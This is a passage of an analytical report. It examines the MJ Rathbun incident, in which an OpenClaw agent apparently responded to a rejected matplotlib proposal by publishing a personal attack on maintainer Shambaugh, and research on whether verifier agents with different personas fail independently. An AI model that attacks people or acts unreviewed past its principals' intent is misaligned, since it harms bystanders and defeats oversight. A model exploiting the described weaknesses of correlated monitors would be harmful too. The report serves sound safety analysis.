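The second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), is a useful record of what the agent did, because it includes the commands the agent used to research "the target" and publish the attack. It is less reliable about the merits of the dispute. The agent contrasted its own 36 per cent speed improvement with a 25 per cent improvement that Shambaugh had once contributed. But Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, a saved copy of the proposal, shows that the 36 per cent came from benchmarks in the original task description, which Shambaugh had run himself. The maintainers later decided that the gain depended too much on the machine to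 be worth having.

### What the character file said

The published file opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" It tells the agent to have strong opinions, "call things out" and support free speech. Another line reads "Don't stand down" and tells the agent not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it. OpenClaw's milder default file includes "You're becoming someone" and tells the agent to have opinions and to be resourceful before asking for help.

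The same file also contains restraints, including "charm over cruelty" and, under the heading "The Only Real Rule", an instruction not to be "an asshole" or reveal private information, with anything else allowed. Most readers would say the attack broke the first part of this rule. If so, the agent followed the combative identity and ignored the explicit rule, though the rule was vague enough for a model to treat the attack as self-defence.

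Shambaugh stresses that the file is ordinary. It has none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training, and it does not mention retaliation. Such a file could still plausibly affect an agent's behaviour, since in Bose's tests a one-sentence personality description removed most of a model's refusals. However, the request in those tests was harmless, unlike an attack on a named person.

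After the event, a reader can use the persona file to explain the attack, but could have explained a polite reply with equal confidence by citing "charm over cruelty". Explaining the attack this way is the same mistake as choosing the best persona for a question after seeing the answers.

### What nobody can establish about the file's effect

The agent may not have acted alone. The operator claims not to have ordered the attack or read the post before the agent published it. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human wrote the post while posing as an agent. These are personal estimates by someone closely involved, although he sets out the evidence for each explanation.

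The strongest evidence for the first explanation is the agent's activity on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code. Shambaugh found that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, so software was clearly doing the work. It published the attack eight hours into that period. The operator could still have sent it a short message, however, and has released no private logs.

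Even if the agent acted alone, several facts about the file are missing:

- **Its author.** Some lines contain spelling mistakes that suggest a human wrote them, while others read like a model's writing. The operator says that it is unclear when "Don't stand down" and the line about free speech entered the file.
- **Its history.** Nobody outside has seen which version was in place on the day of the attack. The agent published a copy that matches the operator's but lacks the last several lines.
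- **The model.** The operator switched between models from several companies and has not identified the one that wrote the post.

The operator's other instructions may have mattered as much as the character. The operator told the agent to blog often and to document its dealings on GitHub, so a post about a rejected proposal was close to what the operator had asked for. When the agent reported comments from maintainers, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The character may explain the post's hostility, but these instructions largely explain why the agent posted at all and why no human read the post first. If the agent had needed approval before publishing, it might have done no public harm, even with the same character.

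The case also points to a kind of persona drift that the long-conversation experiments did not test, because the character's text never changed in them. An OpenClaw agent rereads its character file at the start of each session, which restores the character, but the agent can also edit the file, which includes the line "This file is yours to evolve." Any edits carry over to later sessions, and nothing restores the default text. It is not known whether this happened to MJ Rathbun. Making the file read-only would prevent this kind of drift.

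### What reports from real use can show

Both cases are good evidence that certain failures can happen but poor evidence of how often, because only notable failures get reported. If agents had 50,000 proposals rejected, and one rejection in 10,000 led to a public attack whatever the character file contained, there would be five attacks, and journalists would probably find a suspicious line in the file behind each. Showing that combative files make attacks more likely would also require knowing how many agents with such files accepted rejection without attacking anyone. MJ Rathbun contacted many projects, and Shambaugh knows of no other attack by it.

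Deployments do have one advantage over experiments: with enough use, they reveal failures that are too rare to show up in a small test.

*The Lobster in the Machine*, a United Nations University article, describes gstack, a public set of 15 role files for Claude Code that includes a CEO, an engineering manager and a security officer. The team behind gstack reportedly produced 600,000 lines of code in two months. This figure does not show that the roles helped, because there was no comparison team using the same model without roles, and a line count does not measure faults.

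Second-hand accounts add further errors. Ars Technica, a technology news site, withdrew an article about the matplotlib dispute because it contained AI-invented quotations attributed to Shambaugh. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls MJ Rathbun an "alleged AI agent" and warns that people exaggerate what such agents do. It also found that humans were behind a large amount of the supposed AI behaviour on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

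Researchers could test whether the character file can cause personal attacks, and whether it does so only when combined with the instruction to blog. They would give several models the same rejected proposal hundreds of times, with the published file, the default file or no file, and with and without the blogging instruction, and count how often each combination led to a personal attack. This test could not show what caused the attack in February unless the operator identified the model and released the file's history.

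## Whether different characters on one model fail independently

The company's verifier and executor share a model, as do Anthropic's shop manager and shopkeeper. The argument for giving them different characters is that they should make different mistakes, so that a sceptical monitor notices a problem that a pragmatic engineer overlooks. Available measurements suggest that different personas on one model still make many of the same errors. Nobody appears to have tested whether changing the persona reduces shared errors as much as changing the model does.

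### What correlation does to a second check

Suppose that every code change offers a chance to make one serious mistake, such as leaving payment details in an export. The executor makes the mistake with probability p, and the verifier would overlook it with probability q. The mistake reaches customers only if both agents fail:

P(both fail) = pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

The first term is the probability if the agents fail independently. The second depends on r, the correlation between their failures, which is positive when the agents tend to fail on the same changes.

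If each agent fails 10 per cent of the time, the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09r. These rates are illustrative, not measurements.

| Correlation (r) | Both agents fail | Executor's mistakes that the verifier misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 100% |

The last column shows that a verifier's general record can overstate how well it catches the executor's mistakes. At a correlation of 0.6, the verifier would miss 10 per cent of mistakes planted at random, but 64 per cent of those the executor makes.

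Two agents can have correlated failures without sharing a flaw, because some changes are harder than others. If both agents always succeeded on the same half of the changes, and each failed independently on 20 per cent of the rest, each would fail on 10 per cent of all changes and both would fail on 2 per cent. That is twice the 1 per cent expected if their failures were independent across all changes.

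### How often different models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models on Helm both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if models picked wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

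Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. One model from Google and one from Writer chose the same wrong option 99.9 per cent of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

These percentages don't include how often two models fail on the same question, so they are not values of r. Models with little else in common could also choose the same wrong option because it looks plausible. The result still matters for review, since a verifier that would have made the executor's mistake is likely to approve it. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the marking model overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company.

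Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured r directly. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

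The nine models' majority vote was right on 72 per cent of items, while a simulation of independent judges with the same individual error patterns predicted 94 per cent. Differences in item difficulty explained at most about a third of the shortfall across three datasets. Many of the sentences are ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. However, the correlation was 0.44 on RewardBench, which tests choosing the better of two responses and has clearer correct answers.

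More capable models do not necessarily make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 (95 per cent interval: 0.42 to 0.68). The interval is wide because each model made only about 30 errors.

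Errors overlapped much less between these frontier models and small open-weight ones, with an average correlation of 0.07, but the small models made many more errors. Adding five small models to the six frontier models about doubled the number of effective votes. However, the majority vote of all eleven was slightly less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone, so an independent second agent is useful only if it is also reasonably accurate.

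### Different personas on one model

According to *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of systems in which agents discuss an answer, most teams of agents run on a single base model, and few studies test persona diversity as a separate variable.

Coburn, Sanner and Silver (2026), in *Social Chain of Thought*, most directly measure whether characters on one model fail independently. Their system has one model play five medical specialists, chosen to suit each case, who propose and debate diagnoses. On Qwen-2.5-32B, the correlation between agents' errors was 0.690 when they shared a persona and 0.648 when their personas differed. On a Gemma 4 model, the figures were 0.667 and 0.644. The confidence intervals overlap, so the small reductions could be due to chance.

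Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, gave GPT-5.5 Chat three characters that resemble the company's more closely. A sceptic looked for contradictions, an advocate accepted reasonable paraphrases, and a domain expert checked that the evidence covered every part of a claim. All three judged the same claims against the same evidence. Over six datasets, the correlation between two characters' errors ranged from 0.52 to 0.86, depending on the pair, and was highest for the advocate and the domain expert. If these judgements come from the second round, when each character had read the others' arguments, the discussion may have caused some of the correlation.

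Rewriting the characters helped only a little. Ji had a model revise the three prompts after examining their failures, but 49 of 120 test items stayed wrong under every version. If seven versions had each independently been wrong on half the items, all seven would have been wrong on only about one item.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) comes closest to comparing the effects of changing personas and changing models, because it varied both. The experiment tested 23 mostly small models, each with teams of three personas that ranged from nearly identical to as different as possible. Agents with very different personas disagreed in their first answers no more often than agents with similar ones. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) describes a related effect, "persona collapse", in which a model is given many personas that should lead to different behaviour, but the differences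 disappear.

Mixed teams, made up of different models, corrected more of their mistakes. When the majority was wrong in the first round, discussion overturned its answer 63.7 per cent of the time in mixed teams and 42.9 per cent in teams built on one model. However, Ferreira and colleagues measured disagreement and accuracy, not the correlation between errors. Two personas could disagree equally often but on more useful questions. A mixed team may also correct more mistakes because one member is more capable.

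*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that different personas preserved diversity and improved accuracy, and that two agents with "full diversity" did better than 16 with none. The second result is little evidence for the effect of personas alone if full diversity also includes different models.

The following table applies the joint failure formula to the measured correlations, again assuming that each agent fails 10 per cent of the time.

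| Agents compared | Task | Correlation | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families | Sentence inference | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| Three frontier models from different companies | Choosing the better response | 0.56 | 6.0% |
| Three characters on GPT-5.5 Chat | Checking claims | 0.52–0.86 | 5.7–8.7% |
| Different specialists on one model | Diagnosis | 0.64–0.65 | 6.8% |
| The same specialist twice on one model | Diagnosis | 0.67–0.69 | 7.0–7.2% |

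The comparisons in the table differ in task as well as in agent, so they don't establish that different models are more independent than different personas. Hossain and colleagues ran five small models with two answer formats each and found that the result can reverse with the task. On one dataset, errors were less correlated between two formats on the same model than between different models, and on another they were more correlated.

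A fair test would give the same faulty changes to two runs of one persona, to two personas on one model, and to two models with one persona. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have made this comparison, so there is no good evidence that different characters can replace different models. The diagnosis study suggests that changing the character has little effect on shared errors.

### Shared weaknesses and conformity

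Agents can share an error because they start with the same weakness or because one persuades the others. Reid and colleagues call the first case monoculture collapse. They illustrate it with a hypothetical bank that uses five fraud-detection agents, all adapted from one base model. Fraudsters find a kind of wording that the base model misreads, every agent approves the fraudulent transactions, and the system reports high confidence because all five agree. In the software company, the shared weakness could be poor refusal training, or the link inside the model that lets some characters suppress refusal.

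In the second case, conformity bias, agents accept and repeat one agent's error until their agreement looks like confirmation. Ji found signs of this. The first character to speak tended to sway the others towards its preferred verdict, and the panel's accuracy on scientific claims ranged from 73.2 to 81.2 per cent depending on the speaking order. The company's verifier faces a similar pressure if it reads the executor's confident report before the code.

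Monoculture and conformity need different tests. For monoculture, Reid and colleagues suggest giving every agent the same unfamiliar cases and measuring how similar their responses are. The cases need known answers, because agents also agree when they are all correct. For conformity, they suggest showing an agent made-up wrong answers attributed to its peers and counting how often it abandons a correct answer. They also warn that conformity is more likely when no agent is assigned to criticise or verify, which is a point in favour of the company's verifier.

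In *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that shared models, prompts or sources of evidence can make agents behave alike, so their agreement may look like stronger evidence than it is. They also stress that interaction between agents can reduce risk as well as increase it.

### What a correlated check still catches

A second check can be useful even when its failures are correlated with those of the first. At a correlation of 0.6, the illustrative verifier reduces the rate of serious mistakes from 10 to 6.4 per cent. If those mistakes are leaks of payment details, preventing about a third of them could easily justify the cost of a review.

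The diagnosis study suggests that most of this benefit comes from having a second agent look at the case, and little from changing the persona. With the correlations measured on Qwen, a second agent with the same persona would reduce mistakes from 10 to 7.2 per cent, and one with a different persona would reduce them to 6.8 per cent.

A narrow job may also help by making the verifier less likely to fail. An agent that only has to decide whether an export contains payment details has less to keep track of than one that must design and write the whole feature. The two agents cannot fail together more often than the more reliable one fails, so if the verifier overlooked this mistake only 2 per cent of the time, at most 2 per cent of changes could leak payment details, however strongly the failures were correlated. This benefit comes from the agent's task and the information it receives, and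 would not require a sceptical personality.

Different specialists may also help find more possibilities. Coburn and colleagues' panels found more of the correct diagnoses than a single agent on every model except the smallest, with gains of 4 to 12 percentage points. Repeated sampling from one agent did not match these gains. Part of the gain may come from how the system combines answers. The panel collects every specialist's suggestions before debating them, whereas a majority vote over repeated samples can discard a correct diagnosis that appears only once. A team of reviewers that lists possible faults for someone else to check could benefit in the same way.

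### When a second agent makes the work worse

So far, the verifier could only catch a mistake or miss it. If it can overwrite the executor's work, it can also replace something correct with something wrong. Suppose that the executor's work is faulty with probability p, and that the second agent repairs a share c of faulty work and breaks a share b of good work. The share of good work then changes by

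p × c − (1 − p) × b

If 10 per cent of the executor's work is faulty and the second agent repairs 30 per cent of those faults, the second agent does net harm once it breaks more than 3.3 per cent of the good work. If only 2 per cent is faulty, the limit falls to about 0.6 per cent. An agent that can overwrite the executor's work therefore has to be more careful when the executor is better.

Discussion often corrects more answers than it spoils. In the experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, agents changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6 per cent of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0 per cent. But Ji's three-character panel was less accurate on scientific claims than a single agent using a smaller model, scoring 76.9 per cent compared with 81.3 per cent.

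In *MARS* (2025), giving reviewers conservative or aggressive personas brought almost no improvement over using reviewers without personas. Aggressive reviewers often criticised correct answers unnecessarily, which could lead the agent making the final decision to change them.

Keeping the original attempts reduces this risk. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) compares a system that refines solutions through interaction with one that selects the best of several attempts. When the task was to find a short route between 100 points, the interacting system's routes were longer than the selecting system's, by about 5 per cent with Gemini and 7 per cent with GPT-4o.

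A verifier that can only approve or reject code cannot damage it directly, but it can block good code. Its rejection can also lead the executor to rewrite a correct change and break it, as happened in TeamBench's Django example. Good code is therefore still at risk if the executor must act on every objection.
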